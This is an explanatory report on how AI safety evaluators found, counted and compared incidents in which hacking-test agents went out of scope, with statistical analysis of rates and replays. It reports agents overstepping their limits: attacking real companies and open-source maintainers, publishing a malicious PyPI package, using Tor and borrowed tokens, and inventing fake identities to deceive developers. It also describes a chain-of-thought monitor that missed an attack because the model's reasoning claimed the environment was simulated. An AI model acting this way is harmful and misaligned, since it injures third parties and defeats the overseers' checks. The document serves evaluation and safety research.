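A misconfiguration can give an agent internet access without the agent doing anything wrong. That access is not evidence of the agent's propensities, though what the agent does with it may be. Breaking out of a closed test is itself an unsanctioned action, and the agent takes it despite a warning, because a control that blocks the internet shows that the evaluator wants the agent to stay off it.

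This warning is less clear in a hacking test than elsewhere, because the agent's assignment is to get past controls and it may not be able to tell which barriers are part of the exercise and which protect everybody else. This is a fair defence of an agent that breaks through a barrier outside the exercise, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's agents, which were also cheating on the benchmark and coordinating through a channel they were not supposed to have.

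The two kinds of failure also overlap. Opus 4.7's environment had a direct internet connection. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the task, and the research model got online by sending its traffic through the machines it was attacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the models had no need to "hack out" of anything, which seems right, since nobody had closed these routes. But Mythos 5 and the research model still had to find their routes, and they did so using the skills that the test was measuring.

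The incidents need different remedies. Checking the network before each test should catch an open connection. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may stop being true as models improve. It was already untrue of the OpenAI incident, in which agents used a flaw that nobody had known about, so checking the settings would not have revealed a problem.

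### What AISI's agents had not been told

AISI's agents and those in Irregular's environments both worked with cyber classifiers off and over long runs. Anthropic's seven runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Agents in both settings tended to turn to outsiders when the intended route was blocked. They also came across traces of other agents, such as the suspicious accounts on the site that Opus 4.7 attacked.

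Agents in Irregular's environments were told they had no internet access. If an agent then reached the internet, either the evaluator was wrong or the internet was fake, and the second explanation is not absurd in a test full of invented companies. Anthropic accepts that its false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. It now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Unlike the old statement, this instruction still applies if an agent finds internet access, whether that internet is real or fake.

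AISI's agents were given no such statement, and an agent that has just installed working software from the internet has little reason to think the next website is a copy. OpenAI adds that AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope, whereas Anthropic's prompts set no boundaries. AISI's agents therefore had better information about where the exercise ended, so a mistake about the two developers on GitHub is harder to excuse than a mistake about PyPI.

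The false statement also doesn't excuse all of Anthropic's cases equally. It gives an agent a reason to think its target is fictional, but Opus 4.7 wrote that the company and its users were real and kept attacking them on the assumption that somebody had arranged it.

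## How are unsanctioned actions found and counted?

AISI counted 19 actions and Anthropic counted four incidents, both by sorting through a very large amount of text. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, find the runs where it happened, read them, decide which actions were out of scope, group those actions and judge how serious they were. A different choice at any of these steps could have produced a different count from the same events.

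### From an alarm to a list of runs

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI had ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

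That hour is the time AISI took to react to the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before it set off an alarm. The alarm also depended on how the agent chose to connect to GitHub. Over an ordinary connection, its traffic might have looked much like that of an agent downloading tools, which AISI allowed.

The alert led AISI to one run. Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs for anything similar, combining automated scanning with manual analysis by experts. In an automated scan, another language model typically reads and labels each transcript, and people then check what it has flagged. A week before the incident, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had described a monitor of this kind, which labelled both whole runs and single actions. The researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested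 it on cases of cheating already found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because it can miss cases, they treat its counts as lower bounds.

A scanner has to judge a model mainly by what it does. In the cheating study, models often did not mention the rule-breaking action in their chain of thought. Asking them afterwards also worked poorly, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

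Written reasoning can also mislead a scanner. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, using them to read the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the run in which Mythos 5 released a malicious package on PyPI, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

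Expert reading should correct such mistakes, but experts can't read everything. AISI produces thousands of transcripts, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), and the PyPI transcript alone contains almost 1,900 numbered steps. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript, but people still mostly see what a scanner has selected.

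### Two searches of past evaluations

After the incident, AISI began checking its older evaluations for similar behaviour. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts with close to four million messages, according to iTnews, which cited the technical report. iTnews did not report what the scan found, and AISI said in its own post only that the audit was under way.

Earlier evidence suggested that a search might find something. The cheating study describes a model that AISI had accidentally given an impossible task. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service on the open internet, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, though AISI accepts that it might have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, but only to make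 sure that cheating has not inflated the scores. A reviewer doing this could easily miss an agent that attacked a third party but failed to get the flag, because the attack would not have raised its score.

If a search of *n* runs can detect every case and finds none, the true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. For 40,000 transcripts, that is about 1 in 13,000. But the average transcript in AISI's search had only about 100 messages, whereas two of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 1,900 and 2,100 actions. If the audit found no further cases, that would mostly be evidence about short runs rather than the long runs that produced the known cases.

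Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. It used an AI agent to search the runs, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling files for METR's independent review, scanned them, and found the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

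The *sensitivity* of a search is the share of real cases that it finds. Finding three of four incidents would be a sensitivity of 75%, but that figure is misleading about why the search missed the fourth. According to Anthropic, the search never covered the transcripts that contained it, so a complete list of the environments with internet access would have helped more than a more careful reader. Preparing for an outside review improved Anthropic's count before the reviewer had investigated anything.

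Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

This search makes another gap in coverage much less likely. It is weaker evidence that the reviewing model detects an incident when it reads one. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in sixteen, and these four may have been easier to spot than most because they were serious. Anthropic's wording is also consistent with any number of milder cases.

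### Deciding what was out of scope

Readers of flagged transcripts need a *coding rule*, a written instruction for deciding whether an action counts as unsanctioned. Evaluators should define its scope before anyone reads the transcripts. Otherwise, readers may define it to fit whatever they have already found alarming.

In its cheating study, AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model uses it as a shortcut to its goal that the task was not meant to permit. The definition covers searching the internet for a solution, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking machines that are not targets. All five models in the study tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

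For the July incident, AISI used a narrower definition and counted only out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Under the broader definition, more than ten of the 122 runs might well have qualified. AISI's post on the incident describes the 19 cases as "beyond the scope of the testing parameters" but doesn't explain how it decided this. The readers had no explicit prohibitions on internet conduct to check the actions against.

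Even with a good definition, some cases will be arguable, so two people should apply it independently, and the evaluator should publish how closely they agreed. Percentage agreement is a poor measure when most runs are uneventful. Suppose two readers each flag ten of 122 runs, with no runs in common. They disagree about all 20 flagged runs, but their agreement is still 84% because neither flagged the other 102.

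Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the share of runs on which the readers agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how many runs each of them flags, then kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, *e* is about 0.85 and kappa is slightly below zero. If the readers had agreed on eight of their ten flagged runs, plain agreement would be 97% and kappa about 0.78.

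AISI's incident post doesn't mention a second reader or a measure of agreement. The cheating study includes a partial check, comparing the monitor's results with cases found by hand, but this doesn't show whether two people would have picked the same cases.

Anthropic had a related problem in the experiments that followed its incidents, which relied heavily on language models to classify outputs. Its researchers designed these graders and read the outputs they flagged, but could not check every classification. Anthropic therefore has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should distort both conditions similarly. A count of incidents involves no such comparison, so any grader error directly affects the total.

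The coding rule must also specify whether failed attempts count. AISI counts them in both the July case and the cheating study. In its July post, Anthropic describes its incidents as cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. By that standard, most of the campaign against the GitHub maintainer would not count, because the agent gained only brief access to one stranger's isolated environment. If Anthropic used AISI's standard, it would have to add every run in which Claude attacked a real system and failed to get in, but it does not report in the post whether there were any.

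For a study of propensity, AISI's rule is the better one, since a failed attack is still an attempt.

### Actions, runs or campaigns

AISI's count of 19 "actions" depends on where the person reading the transcript decides each action begins and ends. A single action may involve many commands, and an agent that sends five files to two developers has arguably taken one action, two, or five. Anthropic calls each use of a tool an action, so the 1,881 actions in its PyPI transcript can't be meaningfully compared with the 17 that AISI attributes to Mythos 5.

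The same events can be stated in several ways:

| Unit | AISI's case | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct unsanctioned actions | 19 | No comparable count |
| Runs | 10 | 7 |
| Connected behaviours or incidents | "A few" | 4 |
| Entries in a public register of AI incidents | 1 | 1, for the first three |

The last row comes from outside organisations that track AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists all 19 actions as one incident, which it dates from 26 July, a day later than AISI does. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) groups Anthropic's first three incidents into a single entry, although they involved three different models and three victims. Trends based on counts of entries in such registers therefore partly reflect how the disclosures were bundled.

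No single unit suits every purpose. A list of actions helps people who want to know what kinds of attack to defend against, but it makes one long campaign look like a widespread problem. Runs are better for calculating a rate, because the evaluator decides how many to start and each one either contains an unsanctioned action or doesn't. Counting runs can still overstate how often the behaviour arose independently, as it does where AISI's agents influenced one another. Grouping runs into connected campaigns deals with that problem, but it leaves very small numbers and requires another judgement about which runs are connected.

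The number of people or organisations affected is a separate count. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, while one run of Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 outside systems. AISI's post doesn't give this count, and it describes all ten runs as "targeting real people and organisations". The technical report, as quoted by Willison, says only that the 19 instances included such cases. This is more accurate, because GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, for example, were aimed at its assigned target and at another AI agent's account.

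### Rating severity

A count of actions needs a severity rating beside it, because a total gives every action the same weight. AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause real-world harm, so an attack that failed only because a stranger was alert could still be rated as serious. The post identifies the four most significant behaviours but does not include the scale or the rating of each event.

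Anthropic's September analysis instead rates three aspects of each of three models' conduct on a colour scale, from green (less concerning) through yellow to red (more concerning), and describes the ratings as subjective. Mythos 5 received two reds, for ignoring strong evidence that its environment was real and for disregarding whether that mattered. Opus 4.7 received a green for accepting that its target was real, although it believed the target was part of the exercise, and two yellows, for showing too little concern about real effects and for failing to check whether it had authority to act.

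Yet in July Anthropic had called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its impact. The two judgements are compatible, because harm depends on both how the model behaved and what it happened to reach. So "the most severe incident" is unclear unless the evaluator says whether it is rating the damage done, the damage that was possible or the model's conduct.

### What to divide by

The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. Dividing the three incidents by the total number of runs gives about 1 in 47,000, which is wrong even as a simple rate because it counts incidents instead of affected runs.

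The larger problem is the denominator, which should include only runs in which the action was possible. An agent in a properly closed environment can't attack anyone outside it, so its good behaviour isn't evidence of restraint. Anthropic selected runs where Claude "could have obtained" internet access, which doesn't mean those runs had a working connection. It also says that most of its cyber evaluations are not connected to the internet. Many of the 141,006 runs may therefore have had no way to reach it. If, for illustration, only one in a hundred could, the rate would be six in about 1,410, or 1 in 235.

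Anthropic's wider search shows how little the original fraction means. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. The apparent rate has fallen by a factor of more than 2,500 since July because Anthropic searched more transcripts, even though it found an additional incident and the models' behaviour in these runs did not change.

AISI's denominator is much better because all 122 agents had open internet access, and its rate is 10 in 122, or about 8%. But an agent's opportunity to act also depends on how long it runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and its internal research model both worked at length on their intended targets before they turned to outsiders. If those runs had ended after an hour, evaluators would have recorded both as clean.

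AISI ended every run still in progress on 28 July, so some of its runs may be clean only because the agent was stopped before it went out of scope. An evaluator could allow for this by reporting the number of runs, the hours of agent activity, and how many runs ended because the agent finished or because somebody stopped it.

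## Do the counts show that one model is more prone to this than another?

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test (89%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of runs in which each model went out of scope, which was nine for Mythos 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within those runs the two models were about level, with Mythos 5 averaging 1.9 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol taking two in its only one. These counts are not adjusted for how many runs each model had in total.

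### The rates per run

AISI published the run totals for both models, and the rates and intervals below follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI could repeat the test thousands of times under the same conditions, each model's share of affected runs would settle at some long-run rate. A few dozen runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. The intervals here are Wilson intervals, which give the range of long-run rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If *p* is the observed share of affected runs and *n* is the number of runs, the interval contains every rate *r* that differs from *p* by at most 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). The simpler textbook formula works badly for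 small counts and would put the lower end of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval below zero.

The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap slightly, which doesn't settle whether the rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the rates more directly. The two models had 78 runs in total, and ten were affected. If the choice of model made no difference and the ten affected runs fell at random among the 78, GPT-5.6 Sol would have one or none of them 1.7% of the time, which is the one-sided *p-value*. The more usual two-sided p-value is 2.0%, because it also includes results at least as improbable in the opposite direction, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol having nine or all ten.

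A p-value of 0.02 means that a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the models were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent. It does not mean that there is a 98% chance that Mythos 5 is more prone. The size of the difference is also very uncertain. The observed gap is 18 percentage points, but its 95% interval (by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals) extends from about 3 to 33 points. One more affected run by GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised the two-sided p-value to 0.10, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

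Comparing Mythos 5 with the other six models combined gives a firmer result. Those six had one affected run in 79, and the p-value is about 0.0003. If the runs were independent, chance would be a poor explanation for Mythos 5's total, even allowing for the fact that it was singled out for having the highest count of the seven. The counts give no such evidence of a difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the five models with no affected runs (p = 0.44).

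Those clean records also give limited reassurance about any single model, because 44 runs spread over five models average just under nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to about 28% (the one-sided 95% bound), since at that rate it would get nine clean runs 5% of the time. A model with Mythos 5's observed rate of 21% would do so about one time in eight. One of the five could therefore be that prone, though it is very unlikely that all of them were, since the chance of 44 clean runs would then be roughly 1 in 30,000.

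### Agents that used another agent's account

All of these p-values assume independent runs, but AISI's runs were not independent. The Hacker News reported that the Mythos 5 agent that published its GitHub login details had also placed the same malicious installer in 145 code repositories. The login details were an access token, which works much like a password, and agents in three other runs used it. One was the affected GPT-5.6 Sol run, and the other two were probably Mythos 5 runs, because AISI apparently counted GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the account as an unsanctioned action and found no such actions by any model besides these two.

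It isn't clear whether these agents would have stayed in scope if they had not found the token. The table gives the comparison under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All affected runs were independent | 9 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Two Mythos 5 runs followed from another | 7 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0.054 | 0.068 |
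| Three Mythos 5 runs followed from another | 6 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0.093 | 0.12 |
| Two Mythos 5 runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol run followed from another | 7 of 43 | 0 of 35 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

The assumption that three Mythos 5 runs were dependent is purely hypothetical, but two is a reasonable reading of the reports, and two is enough to raise the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold. Excluding those two runs instead of counting them as clean makes little difference (7 of 41 gives a two-sided p of 0.063).

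The last row shows that correcting for dependence can also make the difference look stronger. That correction is probably wrong here, because GPT-5.6 Sol also put its own malicious server on the internet. Nothing in the published reports connects that server to the borrowed account, so the run would still count as affected.

The evidence for a difference between Mythos 5 and all the other models is stronger. Even if only six of its runs count, the p-value is about 0.008, so Mythos 5's high total is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, these adjustments cover only the one kind of influence that anyone has reported. Agents could also have come across each other's code or posts without using an account, and agents that started later had more of this material to find. If AISI ran most of one model's attempts earlier than another's, the two models were therefore tested under slightly different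 conditions.

### Other differences between the runs

If luck doesn't explain the difference, the conditions of the runs might. AISI used two ranges, and its post does not give the number of runs each model had on each. A commenter on security specialist Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), working from AISI's technical report, wrote that the faulty prompts arose on the harder range, where AISI sometimes gave agents the other range's instructions by mistake. If that is right, a model with more runs on the harder range had a more difficult task and was also more likely to be told, in effect, that the task was impossible.

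This alone could produce a large difference between two identical models. Suppose both models go out of scope in 30% of runs with a faulty prompt and never otherwise. If 30 of Mythos 5's runs had the faulty prompt and three of GPT-5.6 Sol's did, we would expect nine affected runs for Mythos 5 and about one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is what AISI found. This can't be the full explanation, because AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with correct instructions. Such an extreme imbalance would also be surprising, but a milder one could account for part of the gap. AISI could check by comparing the models separately within each combination of range and prompt, although some of those groups would contain very few runs.

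The length of the runs matters for similar reasons. AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing power an agent may use changes the capability it measures, including how difficult a task the agent can solve. A bigger budget also gives an agent more time to run out of legitimate ideas. Suppose Mythos 5's runs had averaged 20 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's five. Mythos 5 would have had one affected run for every 96 hours of activity and GPT-5.6 Sol one for every 175. Mythos 5's rate per hour would then be less than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though its rate per run is seven times as high. These durations are invented, but the most serious run did last more than a day.

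AISI's evaluations do not always give each model the same number of attempts. In the hacking exercises that AISI used to assess Claude Mythos Preview, models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus averaged ten runs, while those from GPT-5 onwards averaged five. Uneven run counts are reasonable for estimating success rates, because success is fairly common, but halving the runs makes it much more likely that a rare behaviour will not appear at all.

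Differences in tools could also affect the counts. For instance, the software that runs an agent may control when its transcript is compacted, and frequent compaction gives the agent more chances to mistake its own guesses for facts. Evaluators would need to know how often the software compacted each model's transcripts before attributing the resulting mistakes to the model.

Capability is harder to separate from propensity. A run counts as affected only if the agent gets stuck, thinks of a route outside the exercise, decides to take it, and gets far enough for somebody to record an unsanctioned action. Suppose two equally willing models each go outside the exercise in a quarter of the runs in which they get stuck. If one gets stuck in 80% of its runs and the other in 12%, their overall rates will be 20% and 3%, again close to AISI's figures. Dividing the number of affected runs by the number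 in which the agent got stuck, where an evaluator can identify them, would compare the models' restraint more fairly.

It isn't clear whether greater capability raises or lowers the count. A very capable model may solve the task before it has reason to try an outside route, while a weak one may never find such a route or may fail at an early step. Mythos 5's agent initially failed the check that GitHub uses to keep out automated sign-ups, then found another way to register. A weaker agent with the same plan might have stopped there. According to the comment on Schneier's post, Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any of its affected runs. This is consistent with the model getting stuck before it tried an outside route, though some of those runs may have ended only because AISI stopped them or they used up their budget.

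The distinction between capability and propensity may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use a model, since a highly capable model with ordinary restraint can be more dangerous than a reckless one that can't open an account. But it matters a great deal to the developer, because training a model to respect limits won't help if harder tasks explain its higher count.

Switching off the cyber classifiers may also have affected some models more than others. A developer that relies heavily on a classifier may have put less effort into training the model itself to refuse hacking requests. Its model would then look worse in AISI's test than in normal use. Readers can't tell from the table of rates whether this happened, because AISI had no matching runs with the classifiers on.

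The products also differ. iTnews reported that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, and that the model lacks the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. If so, AISI's set-up was closer to what Mythos 5's customers use than to what ordinary OpenAI customers use. But AISI says neither model is commercially available in the configuration it tested.

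### What caused a particular action?

One way to attribute a single action is to ask whether it would still have happened if one thing had been different. Several things may each have been necessary, so it makes little sense to divide the responsibility into percentages. The attack on the open-source project, for example, needed both an open internet connection and an agent that would treat a stranger as a target on almost no evidence.

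Willison attributed the attacks mainly to the set-up, and Schneier to the instructions. After reading the prompt, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, which he calls "genie behaviour". The term fits well when an agent uses the open internet because nobody told it not to. It fits less well when an agent publicly denies that its code is malicious and invents a second person to support the denial, because a gap in the scope of a hacking exercise has no bearing on whether to lie to a stranger.

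Both explanations also concern why the behaviour was possible at all. Conditions shared by every run can't explain on their own why Mythos 5 had more affected runs than the other models. But they can reveal a difference between models that a closed network would hide, because even models with very different tendencies will all look well behaved on one. Both the model and the set-up could therefore be responsible.

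The four Mythos 5 runs that exposed attack tools to the internet used the same method as the one GPT-5.6 Sol run that did so. Since models from two developers arrived at this method independently, the task probably steered them towards it. Mythos 5 exposed attack tools in 9% of runs (4 of 43) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3% (1 of 35), a difference that could easily be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.37).

The attempts to deceive the two developers are the most alarming part of the case, but they are the least useful for comparing models because AISI describes the fake identities and messages as one effort by one agent. If both models were equally likely to do this, there would still be a 55% chance that the only such run came from Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 had more runs. The episode is strong evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way without being asked to, but it is no reason to think that GPT-5.6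 Sol would not. This run also accounts for a large share of the headline figure, since the commenter on Schneier's post counted seven of Mythos 5's 17 actions in it.

If the Mythos 5 agent had kept its token private, GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably have taken one unsanctioned action instead of two. But GPT-5.6 Sol used the token to access the borrowed account, and finding a token doesn't give an agent permission to use it. The action should count toward GPT-5.6 Sol's total, with a note that another agent made it possible.

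The reports differ about why the token was public. iTnews described an attempt to help other agents, but The Hacker News reports that the agent was using GitHub to send commands to machines it hoped to control. Other agents then found the token, and instead of replacing it, the agent wrote them a set of rules. In this version, the agent began to cooperate only after others had found the token. That is still worth reporting, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos 5 tends to look for allies.

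### Should evaluators name models, and should anyone rank them?

Evaluators have good reasons to name a model even when the data are too weak for a ranking. The companies in Project Glasswing may be running Mythos 5 on networks that matter to them, and they would want to know that it spent more than a day attacking a stranger's software. Other evaluators can use the information to tighten their controls before they test the same model. An evaluator can tell the developer privately, but it can't easily reach all these companies and evaluators that way.

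Naming the model also lets people combine evidence from different tests. The malicious package on PyPI also came from Mythos 5, in a different environment and with a different task. Two unusual attacks on public software by the same model are only two cases, but they do more to justify concern about Mythos 5 than a small change in the p-value from AISI's test would.

The main argument against ranking the models concerns how readers will use the numbers. AISI did not present the 17-to-2 split between the models as a comparison, and The Hacker News called it "a count, not a rate". The run totals in AISI's post are enough to calculate a rate, but dividing by the number of runs doesn't correct for any of the differences between the runs.

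A different test can also reverse the order. NIST, the US standards agency, counted how often models solved hacking tasks by finding the answers online. On the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark, it found three instances by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3, an older OpenAI model. It found none by any other model, including four of Anthropic's, so a ranking based on this count would have put OpenAI last. But looking up an answer is far less serious than attacking a stranger, and NIST's count had a similar weakness to AISI's because the number of attempts varied between models.

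Rankings can conflict even for two models from one developer. OpenAI reports that in its alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on most kinds of restriction and get worse on one. A single ranking would hide which kind got worse, and a customer would want to know that.

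Ranking by raw counts would also favour models that evaluators have barely tested. Suppose another model attempted harmful actions at GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate of 1 in 35, but evaluators ran it only nine times. They would see no harmful attempts about 77% of the time. Its developer would then avoid bad publicity without having built a safer model, and would have a reason to prefer less testing.

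AISI's disclosure did not name the other five models, as iTnews noted. This spares their developers an unflattering or undeserved comparison, but it also makes the result for Mythos 5 harder to interpret. If the five include models about as capable as Mythos 5, their 44 clean runs suggest that it is unusual. If they are all much weaker, the clean runs may show only that they never got far enough to attempt an attack. According to Kumari, AISI later noted that other models had also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests, so a customer who avoids Mythos 5 will not necessarily avoid the behaviour. If AISI had named all seven models and given the number and length of each one's runs, readers could have seen how little testing some of the clean records were based on.

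## What can replayed and simulated tests show?

To compare models fairly, an evaluator has to give them the same problem under the same conditions. Two methods do this without affecting a real company or person. In a *replay*, the evaluator restarts a model many times from a saved point in a transcript and records what it does next. In a *simulation*, the evaluator starts a run from the beginning and imitates the websites and people that the model might deal with. Anthropic and AISI used both methods in the autumn of 2026.

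Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of Anthropic's replays and took a severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's simulated runs. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since they measure different outcomes from different starting points. Neither is an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack somebody in an ordinary run.

### One replay, step by step

In the run that ended with a malicious package on PyPI, Mythos 5 settled on its plan at its 67th action. To replay that decision, Anthropic cut the transcript just before that action, leaving the instructions and the model's earlier reasoning, commands and replies to those commands. It gave this transcript to the model as if the run were still in progress. The model wrote its next reasoning and command, but nobody ran the command, so nothing reached PyPI.

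A model chooses its words with some randomness, so each restart can go differently. Anthropic repeated the step many times and used a language model to judge whether Mythos 5 went ahead with the plan in each continuation. It did in about 77% of them.

Replaying one step shows whether the model carries on, but not what it would do afterwards. In a longer replay, something has to answer the model's commands, and Anthropic used a Claude model to invent the replies. A long replay is therefore partly a simulation, and it can go wrong if the replies are implausible.

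The result also depends on what the grader counts. In a separate experiment, Anthropic replayed five steps with the same model from the same point and counted actions outside the sandbox. The rate was about 45%. A replay rate means little unless the evaluator also states the length of the replay and the exact behaviour it counted.

Replays are most useful for showing whether a model's behaviour in one run was typical or a fluke. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped again in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. But once a model has justified continuing, it may keep doing so, and the attack could then last indefinitely. Anthropic does not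 know which of these is closer to the truth.

### Comparing models from the same point

In October, Anthropic applied the method to AISI's most serious run. Kumari reported that three other models starting from the same point had rates between 0 and 13%, compared with Mythos 5's 83%. Those replays started before the attack had begun. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). An evaluator who had chosen the later starting point could have reported that the model attacks 98% of the time.

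AISI's replays of the same run fit this pattern. They started from the compaction summary written just before the agent opened its pull request, when the attack was already under way. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 continued the attack in almost every replay.

Anthropic's September experiments covered more models. It took one decision point from each of three incidents and let nine Claude models write the next step. These are the shares of replays in which a model did not go ahead:

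| Transcript | The model that wrote it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model, neighbouring machines | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, company with the target's name | 17% | About 48% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back in most replays of each of the three transcripts, so its result does not depend on which one is used. Opus 5 did very well on the first transcript but very badly on the second. On the second transcript alone, Mythos 5 would look safer than Opus 5, because it held back in 38% of replays. The October comparison used a single run by Mythos 5, so a different transcript might also have changed its ranking of the four models.

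### Why 83% is not a base rate

A *base rate* is the share of all runs, counted from the first instruction, in which the behaviour occurs. The rate in a replay is *conditional*, because every replay starts with the agent already at the decision point. The two are related by a simple product:

P(attack) = P(reaching the point) × P(attack, once there)

One of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI led to the campaign against the GitHub maintainer. If one run in 43 reaches a point like this and the model attacks from there 83% of the time, a new run has about a 2% chance (0.83/43) of such an attack.

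Even the 2% is very uncertain, because only one run in 43 reached the point. The 95% interval for how often agents reach it is 0.4% to 12%, which puts the base rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 10%. More replays would estimate the 83% more precisely, but they would not narrow this range much, because nearly all the uncertainty is in how often agents reach the point. To reduce that uncertainty, an evaluator has to start more runs from the beginning.

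The 2% also covers only one kind of attack by one route. An agent can go out of scope in other ways, each with its own decision point, and a full base rate would include them all. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs at AISI, so most of the runs with unsanctioned actions involved other routes.

The product also matters when comparing models. A model that attacks in only 13% of replays would still attack more often overall than Mythos 5 if it reached the decision point more than about six times as often. A careless model might well do so, for instance because it fails at the intended task and then searches the internet for anything with a similar name. Replays can't measure this difference because they give every model the same history.

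AISI's earlier study of cheating measured whole runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are base rates for AISI's particular hacking tasks. They cannot be compared with the 83%, because the study also counted much milder conduct than attacking a stranger as cheating.

### Starting where a model went wrong

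Evaluators replay the moments that worry them, which biases the result upwards for the model that produced the transcript. Suppose 100 runs each reach a different decision point, and the model attacks 5% of the time at 90 of the points and 80% of the time at the other ten. Its average rate is 12.5%, so an evaluator would expect 12.5 attacks, eight of them from the ten dangerous points. If the evaluator picks one of the attacks at random and replays it, the expected rate is 53%. The estimate is too high even if every replay is run correctly, because picking from the attacks favors the points where the model was most likely to attack.

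The point was chosen because the original model failed there, not because the other models did. This could make the original model look unusually bad even if all the models were equally likely to attack, but at different moments. On every transcript in Anthropic's September results, the model that wrote it was at or near the bottom of the nine, as one would expect from such a bias. Real differences between models would also contribute to this pattern, and the two explanations are hard to separate with three transcripts.

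An evaluator could reduce the bias by setting a rule for choosing replay points before reading how the runs ended. The rule might select every point where an agent has run out of intended ways to complete the task, including in runs where it then gave up. The comparison would be fairer still if the evaluator took these points from every model's runs and replayed each model from all of them.

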